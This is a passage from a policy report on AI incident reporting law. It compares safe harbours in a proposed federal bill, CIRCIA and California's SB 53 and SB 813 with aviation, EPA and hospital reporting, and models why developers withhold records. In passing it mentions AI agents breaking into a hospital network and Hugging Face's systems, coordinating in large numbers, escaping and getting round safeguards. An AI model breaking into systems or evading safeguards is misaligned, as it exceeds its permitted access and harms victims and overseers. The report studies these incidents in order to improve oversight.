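Prosecutors would have a similar problem if the developer lied in its report. To charge it under section 1001 with lying to a federal agency, they would need the report as evidence, but the bill bars its use in any criminal case against the developer. The exception for compliance would not clearly help, because the prosecution would enforce section 1001 rather than the Act's reporting rules. The general federal immunity statute avoids this problem because its protection does not extend to prosecutions for false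 statements, and Congress could add the same exclusion to the bill.

Subsection (d) does not distinguish between deliberate and inadvertent wrongdoing. A developer that knowingly ran a dangerous test would get the same protection for its report as one whose agents took it by surprise. Culpability and good faith matter only in another subsection, where they help determine the penalty for breaking the reporting rules. Protecting both developers' reports equally seems reasonable for a use restriction, because other evidence can still prove deliberate wrongdoing, and a developer unsure how a court would judge its motives might otherwise write less frankly. Equal treatment would be much harder to justify if the bill gave developers immunity from suit.

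### Suing without the report

In a variation on the earlier example, an agent again breaks into a hospital's network on May 1, but this time the developer notices and reports the incident to the Secretary on May 6. The developer reports that the agent copied 300 patient files and that an engineer had warned on April 12 that the barriers around the test were faulty. The hospital learns from its own logs who was responsible and sues for negligence. The table shows what the hospital could probably obtain.

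| The hospital's request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The report of May 6 | Refused | The bill keeps the report out of discovery. |
| Drafts of the report | Refused | Staff wrote them solely to prepare the report. |
| The law firm's analysis | Refused | Attorney-client privilege or work-product protection applies, and giving the analysis to the Secretary does not waive it. |
| Server logs from May 1 | Granted | The servers recorded them in normal operation. |
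| The engineer's message of April 12 | Granted | She wrote it before there was anything to report. |
| The security team's timeline | Granted | The team also used it to repair the system. |
| The engineer's testimony | Granted | She can describe her warning without mentioning the report. |

The hospital could therefore prove everything in the report without seeing it, but only if it knows what to look for. If the developer objects that a request for earlier messages is disproportionate, the hospital cannot use the report to respond, even though the report would be the ideal answer.

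The hospital's case also depends on whether the other evidence survives. If the developer's systems had deleted the logs and the April message on schedule, the report might be the only record of the warning. The use restriction would then work much like immunity from suit. A legislature that adopts a use restriction should therefore also require developers to keep the underlying records.

### The report and what people learn from it

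Now suppose the hospital does not know who attacked it. The Secretary reads the developer's report and warns the hospital under the public safety exception. The hospital sues the developer and demands the logs. The logs existed before the report, but without the warning the hospital would never have known to ask this developer for them. It is unclear whether the hospital would be obtaining them "independently of the report".

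Courts have developed a detailed answer to a similar question in criminal law. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), two witnesses refused to answer a grand jury's questions even though a judge had granted them immunity. The immunity barred prosecutors from using their testimony, or any evidence derived directly or indirectly from it, but still allowed charges based on other evidence. The witnesses argued that the Constitution entitled them to complete immunity from prosecution for the crimes they discussed. The Supreme Court held that protection against use and derivative use was enough, as long as the government had to prove that its evidence came from a "wholly independent" source.

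It can be very hard for prosecutors to prove that their case does not draw on immunised testimony. In 1990 a federal appeals court set aside Oliver North's convictions in the Iran-Contra affair because his televised testimony to Congress, given under immunity, might have influenced witnesses. Prosecutors now sometimes seal a record of their evidence before an immunised witness speaks, so that they can show later what they already had.

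If courts read the AI Incident Reporting Act the same way, the hospital could lose access to the logs because the Secretary's warning led it to them. Its lawyers would reply that *Kastigar* protects people whom the government forces to testify, and that a server log does not derive from a report written five days later. The bill does not specify who must prove independence or whether a tip counts as use of the report.

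Developers can argue that the stricter reading encourages frank reporting. A company gains little from keeping its report out of court if the report still leads every victim to sue, so it may report less frankly or look for reasons not to report at all. But outsiders rarely have an independent source of evidence. Under the stricter reading, a developer could put every damaging fact into its report and then argue that any later discovery came from the report.

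CIRCIA has a better rule. It keeps out of court the report and any material created solely to prepare it, but expressly does not affect the discovery of other records. A plaintiff can therefore request a server log regardless of how they learned of it. Congress could add the same discovery provision to the AI bill.

### Protections in existing laws

The AI bill borrows heavily from the two federal cybersecurity laws, whereas California took a different approach. The table compares their main protections.

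| Protection | AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | CIRCIA | 2015 Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption from public-records laws | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No waiver of privilege | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bar on evidence and discovery | Yes | Yes | No general bar | No |
| Limit on regulators' use | Yes, with exceptions for safety and for enforcing the Act | Yes, for facts learned solely from the report | Yes, but the information may help shape cybersecurity rules | No |
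| Immunity from suit | No | Only for filing the report | For monitoring networks and sharing threat information | No |
| Compliance through another standard | No | Yes, through some reports to other federal agencies | Not applicable, because sharing is voluntary | Yes, if the state designates a federal rule |

CIRCIA's immunity applies only to litigation "solely based on the submission" of a report, according to the text on govinfo, the federal government's site for official documents. A court would dismiss a business partner's claim that a company should never have told the government about an attack, but a customer whose data the attackers stole could still sue the company over the theft.

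CIRCIA also gives companies a reason to report before the government asks. If a company fails to report and then ignores a request for information, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, can issue a subpoena. CISA may pass what it obtains by subpoena to prosecutors and regulators, who can use it against the company. The AI bill would allow a penalty for late reporting, but subsection (d) does not expressly remove the protections from a late report.

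CIRCIA's reporting duty has not taken effect yet. CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and the review was still under way on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

The 2015 Act protects companies that voluntarily share technical signs of an attack or ways to defend against one. This might cover a description of how the July agents moved through Hugging Face's systems, but probably not an explanation of why OpenAI's staff let the earlier test continue. The Act also lets companies exchange this information without breaking antitrust law, as PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §1503* explains, which could help rival AI developers warn one another.

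A company planning a permanent system for sharing warnings cannot rely on these protections to last, because the Act may expire within a few weeks. It already lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress did not revive it until November 12, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. Several short extensions followed. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that the latest runs until December 11, 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, but a vote to begin debate on the Senate's version failed in July by 50 to 46, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). If the Act expires, information that companies shared while it was in force stays protected.

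California's SB 53 gives developers the least protection. Its section on incident reports does not restrict how the reports can be used, so the attorney general could use one as evidence that the developer broke the law. The reports are exempt from public-records law, but that exemption does not create a privilege in court, so a victim could also ask the developer for a copy during a lawsuit.

Even SB 53's confidentiality has limits. The state may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The exemption covers only reports to the Office of Emergency Services. If a developer discovers an imminent danger to life and tells the police within 24 hours, as the law requires, it would need another exemption to keep that warning confidential.

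### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

Another California law, SB 813, began as a proposal to give AI companies much stronger protection, although it concerns safety audits rather than incident reports. Under the March 2025 version, a developer could have defeated a claim for injury or property damage by showing that an approved private body had certified its model at the time. The defence would not have applied to intentional misconduct.

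The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), argued that immunity discourages companies from taking care and leaves victims to absorb losses they did not cause. It also pointed out that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies, which would audit their own independence from the industry. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which often disagree about liability, both opposed the bill.

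A later version replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, according to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A victim could have overcome it with evidence of carelessness. Victims already have to prove carelessness in an ordinary negligence case, so the main effect of the change would probably have been to give juries an official reason to trust the developer.

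The governor signed the bill on September 9, 2026, without either protection. Under the final text, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a developer's audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can show the audit to a jury as evidence of care, and the victim can argue that it missed the fault that caused the harm. Audits remain voluntary, and a state agency has until January 1, 2028, to set the criteria for recognising auditors.

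### Companies have little right to silence

A person accused of a crime in the United States can refuse to give evidence against themselves, but the Supreme Court held in 1906 that a corporation cannot. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), a grand jury had demanded the records of two small companies that Randy Braswell controlled, and he argued that handing them over would incriminate him personally. The Court held by five votes to four that he had to produce the records because he held them on the companies' behalf, but that prosecutors could not tell a trial jury that he had produced them.

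An AI developer therefore cannot withhold its logs on the grounds that they reveal a crime. It might argue that a reporting law violates its freedom of speech, since courts have blocked some laws that require companies to publish their views on controversial subjects. That argument is weaker when the law requires a confidential report of facts.

European law gives companies slightly more protection. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a chemicals company challenged the European Commission's questions about a suspected cartel. The Court of Justice held that a company must hand over existing documents and answer factual questions, even if this helps the Commission prove its case. But the Commission cannot make the company admit to breaking the law, and the Court annulled the questions that sought such an admission. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, the Commission could ask a developer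 how many servers its agents had entered and demand the engineer's warning, but it could not make the developer say whether it had breached its safety duties.

A safe harbour for a company is therefore mostly a policy choice. Legislatures can require a developer to report an incident and hand over its logs, and they can allow the report to be used against it. They have reason to offer protection only if it brings in information they would not otherwise get, and they can attach conditions, such as timely and truthful reporting.

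Individual employees, unlike the developer, have a constitutional right to silence. The AI Incident Reporting Act's use restriction protects only the developer. If an engineer tells whoever writes the report that she ignored a warning, the bill would not stop a prosecutor from using the report to build a case against her, so she has good reason to say nothing. Congress could extend the restriction to what employees say for the report, while leaving the logs and earlier messages open to everyone.

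## What protected reporting has achieved in other industries

A safe harbour is useful to a regulator only if it leads people to report things they would otherwise have kept quiet. Since the 1970s, the United States has protected pilots who report their own mistakes. It has done the same for polluting companies since the 1990s and for hospitals since 2005. Researchers and government auditors have studied what each group reported, but few could measure the effect on safety.

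### Why pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for passing such a warning to pilots at other airlines.

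The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to hear about near misses like this one. But it also punishes pilots who break the rules, and it recognised that they would not trust it with their confessions, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* reports. It therefore funded a system run by NASA, which has no power over pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and handles a report as follows:

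1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA an account of what went wrong. The reporter's name is on a separate strip at the top of the form.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days, and may telephone the reporter with questions. They cannot also work for the FAA or an airline.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy.
4. If the report describes a hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts whoever can fix it.
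5. NASA adds selected reports to a public database and destroys the originals.

NASA does not protect reports of crimes or accidents. It forwards them to the authorities with the names attached.

The FAA has promised not to ask NASA who sent a report, and a regulation bars the FAA from using a report, or information derived from one, in any enforcement action. The AI Incident Reporting Act leaves open whether information derived from a report is protected.

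The FAA may still learn of the same mistake from another source, such as a controller who saw it on radar. The pilot can then produce the stamped strip. Under the guidance in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may record a violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if:

- the violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate";
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
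- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

Because of the words "should have known", a pilot who carelessly fails to notice a violation can lose the waiver, whereas the deadlines in US frontier AI laws and bills mostly do not penalise slow detection.

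### What counts as inadvertent

A violation can be accidental without being inadvertent. In *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982), the federal appeals court in San Francisco refused the waiver to an airline captain who had mistakenly landed a passenger jet at the wrong airport in Wyoming. The court compared a person who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee with one who leaves the cup on the edge of a table. The second spill is not inadvertent, because the person chose to take the risk, even if they didn't want the coffee to spill.

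The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears pilots' appeals and investigates accidents, has applied the same distinction. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which the Board agreed that a pilot's conduct was not deliberate but denied the waiver because the conduct was not inadvertent either. Pilots who break a rule on purpose have an even weaker claim to a waiver. In an opinion available on Justia, a federal appeals court upheld the suspension of a pilot named Booher, who had filed a report but did not dispute that his violation was deliberate.

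If an AI law copied this condition, OpenAI would probably not qualify for a waiver over the July attack. Its on-call staff didn't intend an attack on Hugging Face, but in June they chose to let a suspicious test continue.

A regulator trying to prevent the next incident needs to know about such a choice, even if it may be right to punish the company for it. But a developer that expected to lose its protection might leave the choice out of its report. Aviation partly avoids this problem because the inadvertence condition applies only to the waiver. Even if the violation was deliberate, the FAA cannot use the pilot's own report to prove it, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident.

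### Two million reports

NASA's reporting system has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976. In its early days it averaged about 400 a month. In June 2026 it received 11,992, nearly half from airline and air taxi pilots and 2,022 from flight attendants, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026).

Pilots clearly use the system, but we can't tell from a thirtyfold increase in reports whether flying has become safer. The increase could come from more mistakes, more flights or more trust in NASA. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic, so pilots had far fewer chances to make a mistake.

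The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs a separate reporting programme for business and charter operators, had trouble explaining a fall in its own reports in 2025. It suggested seasonal effects, better training and safer flying, but warned that employees might be reporting less. AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025) called reduced participation the more likely explanation, because NASA was still receiving an average of 11,000 reports a month. ACSF (2026) has since said that its data can direct attention to where risk is concentrated but cannot measure how much the risk has changed.

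The FAA similarly warns against using the reports in NASA's database to study trends, because nobody investigates most of them, pilots may slant their accounts to reduce their own blame, and an unknown number of events go unreported. NASA acknowledges that the number of accidents it has prevented is "unknowable".

The system is much better at finding hazards than at measuring how often they occur. In 2023, NASA alerted the FAA that pilots' charts and controllers' charts showed different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near a navigation beacon. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and arranged to correct the charts. One report can be enough to reveal a mistake like this, but measuring how often pilots misread charts would require nearly all of them to report.

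NASA has issued more than 8,150 of these alerts, including 35 in June 2026, but it cannot make anyone act on them. InvestigateWest once reported that only 20% of reports to the system received full processing, and quoted its director at the time as saying that its funding had been flat since 1997.

### After an accident

An airline has no comparable immunity after a crash. The federal rules in eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* require the aircraft's operator to notify the NTSB immediately and file a report within 10 days. The operator must also keep every internal document and memorandum about the accident until the NTSB allows their disposal.

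The duty to notify the Board also covers certain events even if nobody is hurt. They include an in-flight fire, a failure of the flight controls, and a runway incursion that forces an airliner's crew to take immediate action to avoid a collision. Most of these triggers are precise enough for a pilot to apply without legal advice. The state AI laws would require a report of an equivalent near miss only if it involved a serious enough deception.

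Congress has barred the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, according to the statute on GovInfo. The Board can therefore say what it thinks caused a crash without deciding who should pay. Victims can still use the airline's maintenance records to prove their case.

ASRS depends mainly on reports from individuals. An AI developer reporting its own incident would be more like an airline using the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. Under that program, an airline or manufacturer tells the FAA directly about its own violation and corrects it, and the FAA usually forgoes a penalty.

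This arrangement failed in March 2007, when Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure and let the airline keep flying the aircraft, which made another 1,451 flights. The public learned of this only after FAA inspectors took their concerns to Congress. In 2009, Southwest agreed to pay $7.5 million.

Airlines can also set up a joint programme for their employees' reports. Corporate Compliance Insights explains that a committee of one representative each from the FAA, the airline and the union decides whether to accept a report. If all three agree to accept it, the FAA generally takes no action against the employee. This means no official can grant the protection alone, and the airline and union learn of the problem at the same time as the regulator.

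### Polluters that reported themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted its Audit Policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000. It lowers penalties for companies that report their own violations of environmental law. To receive the full reduction, a company must meet nine conditions:

- It found the violation through an environmental audit or a system for managing compliance.
- It was not already required by law to carry out the monitoring that revealed the violation.
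- It told the EPA in writing within 21 days.
- It came forward before the EPA or an outside complainant was likely to discover the violation.
- It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days.
- It took steps to prevent another.
- It had not committed the same or a closely related violation at the site within three years, and the violation was not part of a wider pattern over five years.
- The violation did not cause serious actual harm, create an imminent and substantial danger, or breach an existing order or agreement.
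- It cooperated with the EPA.

The EPA divides a penalty into one part for the seriousness of the violation and another for the money the company saved by breaking the law. A company that meets all nine conditions doesn't pay the part for seriousness. If it meets all except the first, the EPA reduces that part by 75%. In either case, the EPA can still collect the money the company saved.

Suppose a factory saved $100,000 by delaying a new filter and would normally pay another $400,000 for the seriousness of the violation. If it met the other conditions, it would owe $100,000 if it found the problem in an audit and $200,000 if it found the problem by chance. If it did not qualify, it would owe $500,000.

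The EPA presented the number of companies using its Audit Policy as evidence of success. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico questioned this in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), which compared the violations in Audit Policy cases with those the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were typically minor, and more likely to concern paperwork, such as a missing report on chemicals, than emissions.

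The comparison cannot prove that companies reported small violations and hid large ones, though they may have. Companies that audit themselves carefully may have fewer large violations to report. The EPA's conditions also exclude violations that caused serious harm, so some of the worst cases could not have appeared among the self-reports. Still, if most self-reports concern paperwork, the number of reports is a poor measure of how much the regulator has learned about pollution.

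Michael Toffel and Jodi Short reached a more encouraging conclusion in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011). They compared plants regulated under the Clean Air Act that had voluntarily disclosed violations with similar plants that had not, before and after the disclosures. The plants that disclosed later improved both their compliance with the law and their environmental performance. This improvement suggested that regulators had been justified in shifting inspections away from them.

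The two studies are compatible, because a company can report a trivial violation and still be serious about improving. But Toffel and Short could not randomly assign plants to disclose. A plant's managers might have decided to clean up first, then both reported the old violation and bought better equipment, which would make the disclosure a sign of good management rather than its cause.

Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that plants were more likely to report themselves if the EPA had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. So offering a lower penalty seems to work best when a company thinks the regulator may find the violation anyway.

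### What hospitals fail to notice

Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send reports and analyses of medical errors to patient safety organisations, which are expert bodies listed by the federal government with no power to punish anyone. The Act generally keeps this material out of lawsuits, disciplinary hearings and public-records requests. A judge can allow its use in a criminal case if it contains important evidence of a crime that prosecutors cannot reasonably get elsewhere.

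The privilege does not cover a patient's medical record, billing information or any other original record. A hospital cannot protect such a record by sending a copy to a patient safety organisation. If a nurse gives the wrong drug, the patient's lawyer can obtain the medication chart but not the error analysis that the hospital prepared for the organisation.

Courts have disagreed about what the privilege covers. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that a hospital could not use the Act to withhold incident reports that state law required it to make. An AI law that combined a similar privilege with a duty to keep logs would need to explicitly exclude the logs from the privilege.

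We know more about how many incidents hospitals miss than about how many airlines miss, because the inspector general of the US health department has checked hospitals' reporting. Reviewers identified cases of harm from patients' medical records, then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had captured them. In 2012 the inspector general reported that the systems had captured only 14% of these cases.

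HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, updated this figure. The inspector general surveyed hospitals about 266 harm events among their Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), the 154 hospitals that replied had missed 49% of the events and definitely captured about 35%, while it was unclear whether they had captured the other 16%.

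TechTarget calls this an improvement, and it probably is, but the figures are not directly comparable. The 2012 figure covered incident reporting systems, while the new one also includes other ways of detecting harm, such as infection monitoring systems. OR Manager (2025) reports that hospitals most often found the events they captured by manually reviewing medical records, so incident reports alone would have revealed fewer.

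Neither figure shows whether the 2005 Act works, because we do not know how many events hospitals would have captured without it. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file reports that were protected from discovery in lawsuits. But people often overestimate how much an incentive would change their behaviour, and fear of lawsuits was only one reason events were missed. When the inspector general asked why events had been missed, 20% of the answers were that staff could not distinguish the harm from the patient's existing illness, which legal protection would not change, and 16% were that there was no reporting protocol.

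Hospitals also failed to report some harm that they had noticed and were legally required to report. A companion memorandum, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, examined the 94 captured events. Hospitals were required to report 15 of them to the federal Medicare agency or a state, but had reported only five. With so few cases, the true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 62%, and even 62% is low for a legal duty.

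### Regulators and neutral receivers

Pilots report through a voluntary system run by an agency that cannot punish them, while most factories report directly to their regulator. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares such arrangements across nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

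Research has found that regulators usually run the mandatory reporting systems, which mostly cover serious harm and aim to hold companies responsible. Agencies without enforcement powers are more likely to run voluntary systems, which help an industry learn from near misses. A single system rarely does both jobs well, because people who expect a fine are less frank and an agency that has promised not to punish anyone cannot easily force a company to change.

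A neutral receiver also has less of a conflict of interest. Regulators may not want to encourage reports that make their own oversight look poor, and some FAA officials might have felt that way about the Southwest disclosure. NASA has less to lose than the FAA when a pilot reports that an FAA chart is wrong.

Some of the best evidence that reporting affects the public comes from mandatory reporting. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to the attorney general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data even when the thieves also stole the key. When states closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by another 13.1%. Because the complaints came from consumers, companies could not improve the figures by reporting less. The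 study does not show whether companies improved their security because they feared bad publicity, legal action or something else.

Voluntary systems can fail even when they copy a successful one. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a version of ASRS for railway workers and also asked NASA to run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, despite NASA's reputation and confidentiality. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Pilots can report to NASA without their employer's agreement, but the railway system depended on companies agreeing to take part.

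Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established reporting systems, so their comparison is better evidence of how such systems work than of how often new ones succeed. They also did not estimate whether the benefits justified the costs. They generally recommend combining mandatory reports of serious events with voluntary channels for less serious ones, which is roughly what aviation does.

### How much applies to AI

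The most useful thing AI developers could borrow from aviation is a system for sharing reports of near misses. In May 2026, an OpenAI team saw early signs of the behaviour that led to the July attack. Someone outside that team might have recognised the danger if they had heard about those signs, just as a warning from the crew that narrowly missed the mountain might have saved Flight 514. A researcher could have described the behaviour to a neutral agency in one paragraph, without handing over any transcripts.

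But several features that make aviation's system work are missing from frontier AI.

| | US aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who can report | Pilots, cabin crew, controllers and mechanics at many employers | Mostly staff of a few developers |
| Independent evidence | Radar, controllers, other crews and flight recorders | The logs of victims and service providers, if there are any |
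| Main risk of reporting a near miss | A fine or a suspended licence for one person | Fines, lawsuits and lost trade secrets for the company, and perhaps dismissal for the employee |
| Anonymity | Fairly easy, because many crews fly similar routes | Difficult, because the details may identify the developer |

A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace knows that radar may have recorded it, so reporting it to NASA is an easy way to protect against a penalty. But a developer whose agents take over one of its own servers usually knows that nobody outside the company has seen it. A promise to waive a penalty gives a company little reason to report if it never expects to face one, and the EPA's experience with inspected factories suggests that this expectation does affect reporting.

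Independent evidence also helps make reporting more complete. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's databases. More than ten separate systems supply these reports, and a bird can leave a dent that a mechanic will find even if the pilot doesn't report the strike.

Removing names would protect an AI researcher much less than it protects a pilot. After July, an anonymous account of hundreds of agents coordinating on a message board would have identified OpenAI, and perhaps one team within it. Wei and Heim add that labour unions help run some of aviation's reporting programmes and can defend an employee who reports something awkward, but AI companies have almost no unions.

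NASA's practice of destroying original reports would also be unsuitable for a serious AI incident. The practice protects pilots, and investigators can still reconstruct an event from radar data or flight recorders. After an escape by AI agents, the developer's records may be the only evidence. A neutral agency could delete the name of the researcher who filed the report, but the developer should still have to preserve the logs.

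The EPA's conditions would also need to change. If the law required developers to monitor their agents, an incident found through that monitoring would not count as a voluntary discovery, so reporting it would not reduce the developer's penalty. That rule makes sense for a factory with a legally required smoke detector in its chimney, because the EPA can demand the readings anyway. But an AI regulator that lacked the staff to check developers' monitoring might reasonably offer a smaller reduction for promptly reporting incidents found that way.

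The health inspector general's method is worth copying because its reviewers did not ask hospitals to count their own failures. An outside reviewer could check a random sample of agent transcripts for attempts to get around safeguards, then compare the results with the developer's records. This would work for common behaviour. About a quarter of Medicare patients are harmed in hospital, so a sample of 770 patients includes many cases. A random sample of that size would almost certainly miss much rarer events, such as the three break-ins that Anthropic found.

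To find rare events, a regulator would have to search all the transcripts or rely on somebody to report them. The railway example suggests that it should not rely on companies choosing to join a reporting system. When a small railway stays out of a voluntary system, the other companies can still report most of the common hazards, but if one of the half-dozen leading AI developers stays out, a regulator may learn nothing about a large share of the most capable models.

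## Why silence and lost evidence can pay

A regulator that knows about an incident can ask for the developer's records and treat a refusal as evidence against the developer. Economists have shown that, under certain conditions, this suspicion alone makes almost every company disclose what it knows. The argument fails when a company might really have lost its records, and a simple model shows how much information then stays hidden.

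### How silence unravels

Suppose a regulator asks several developers for the records of incidents it has heard about. Each set of records has a score from 0 to 1 for how favourable it is to the developer. Records that score 1 show an unforeseeable accident that staff stopped at once, while records that score 0 show managers ignoring repeated warnings. All scores are equally likely, and each developer wants the regulator to think its score is as high as possible.

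If the regulator assumed that silent developers were average, it would give them a score of 0.5. Every developer with a higher score would then do better by producing its records. Only developers with scores below 0.5 would stay silent, so the regulator should lower its estimate to 0.25. Developers between 0.25 and 0.5 would then gain by disclosing, and the estimate would fall to 0.125. This would continue until only a developer with a score of 0 had nothing to gain from disclosure.

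Economists call this process unravelling. Sanford Grossman described it in 1981. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, published the same year, gives the example of a salesman whose customers assume that anything he leaves out about his product is unfavourable.

The argument needs several premises:

- The regulator knows that the incident happened and that the developer has the records.
- The developer can prove what the records show, and cannot fake them.
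- Disclosure costs the developer nothing.
- Both sides agree on which records are favourable.
- The regulator assumes the worst about silence, and the developer expects it to.

Without these premises, some incidents can stay hidden. Suppose disclosure costs a developer 0.1 on the same scale, in lawyers' fees and exposed trade secrets. By a formula in Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, the worst fifth of incidents would stay hidden. A developer with a score of 0.2 would be left with 0.1 after disclosing, the same as the average score of the developers below it that keep quiet.

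The premise about the regulator's knowledge is probably the hardest to meet in AI. In most weeks a regulator hears nothing from any developer, usually because nothing has happened, so it can infer very little from silence. It can infer much more when a developer stays silent after the regulator has learned of an incident and asked about it.

### When the records might really be gone

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) tried to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not reduce their company's earnings. In his model, investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the idea further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

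An AI regulator faces the same problem when a developer produces no logs. The developer may be hiding them, or it may have lost them and be unable to prove it.

Let q be the probability that a developer still has its records. A developer that has them discloses them if its score is above some threshold t, and otherwise stays silent. A developer with a score of exactly t does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so t must equal the regulator's estimate of a silent developer's score.

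Of all the developers, a fraction 1 − q have lost their records, and their scores average 1/2. Another fraction, qt, are hiding their records, and their scores average t/2. The regulator's estimate is the weighted average of the two groups:

t = [(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

Multiplying out gives qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0. If s is the square root of 1 − q, the positive solution is:

t = s/(1 + s)

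When developers keep their records 75% of the time, s is 0.5 and t is one-third, so the regulator never sees the records of the worst third of incidents. When they keep them 99% of the time, s is 0.1 and only about the worst 9% stay hidden.

| Chance that records survive | Threshold | Disclosed | Deliberately hidden | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% | 21% | 50% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
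| 90% | 0.24 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% | 9% | 1% |

If retention improves from 75% to 99%, 24 more developers in every 100 have records to show, but 40 more disclose them. The other 16 would have had their records anyway but hidden them. They now disclose because genuine loss has become a less believable explanation for silence. A duty to preserve records can therefore increase disclosure even if the law requires no extra reports. These figures assume that all scores are equally likely, but Smith proves that better retention lowers the disclosure threshold for other distributions too.

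Better record retention has its full effect only if the regulator knows about it. If developers started keeping 99% of their records while the regulator still believed the figure was 75%, they could go on hiding the worst third, and only 66% of incidents would come to light instead of 90%. A regulator therefore has good reason to inspect how developers store their logs, even when it isn't investigating an incident.

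### Who gains from lost records

At 75% retention, the regulator treats every silent developer as if its score were one-third. Developers hiding their records have an average score of one-sixth, so they gain one-sixth on average. Developers that really lost their records have an average score of one-half, so they lose one-sixth on average. Each group contains a quarter of all developers, so the gains and losses cancel out.

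In this model, lost evidence helps developers with something to hide and harms the unlucky ones, and developers as a whole do not benefit. A careful developer with a good safety record should want its competitors to keep better logs.

Regulators could avoid penalising developers who lost records through bad luck by never holding missing records against anyone. Rule 37(e) similarly stops federal judges from telling juries that they may presume the worst about evidence a party lost through carelessness. But if the regulator had to treat every silent developer as average, those with worse-than-average incidents would do better to stay silent, and the worst half of incidents would stay hidden.

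A developer may also break its silence when someone else publishes bad news. Suppose it is hiding records with a score of 0.2, and a victim's account then lowers the regulator's estimate from one-third to 0.1. The developer now gains by producing its records, which show that the incident was less bad than people feared. Jung and Kwon suggest that such a disclosure can reveal that managers had been withholding information. The disclosure would be weaker evidence against an AI developer, which might have found the relevant logs only after the victim published, so the regulator should ask when staff first opened them.

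### What the model leaves out

Developers in this model can hide records but not falsify them. If they could falsify them, the regulator would have to doubt favourable records too, and honest developers would gain less from disclosure.

The calculation also assumes that developers are equally likely to lose favourable and unfavourable records. This is doubtful, because a serious break-in may force a security team to wipe servers in a hurry. Suppose developers still lose a quarter of their records, but all of them from the worse half of incidents. If the regulator knows this, it will be more suspicious of silence, and the threshold falls from 0.33 to about 0.21.

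Fines for hiding records would also lower the threshold. Suppose retention is 75%, outside evidence exposes one in ten hidden sets of records, and the fine hurts a developer as much as falling from the best score to the worst. The threshold would then be about 0.24.

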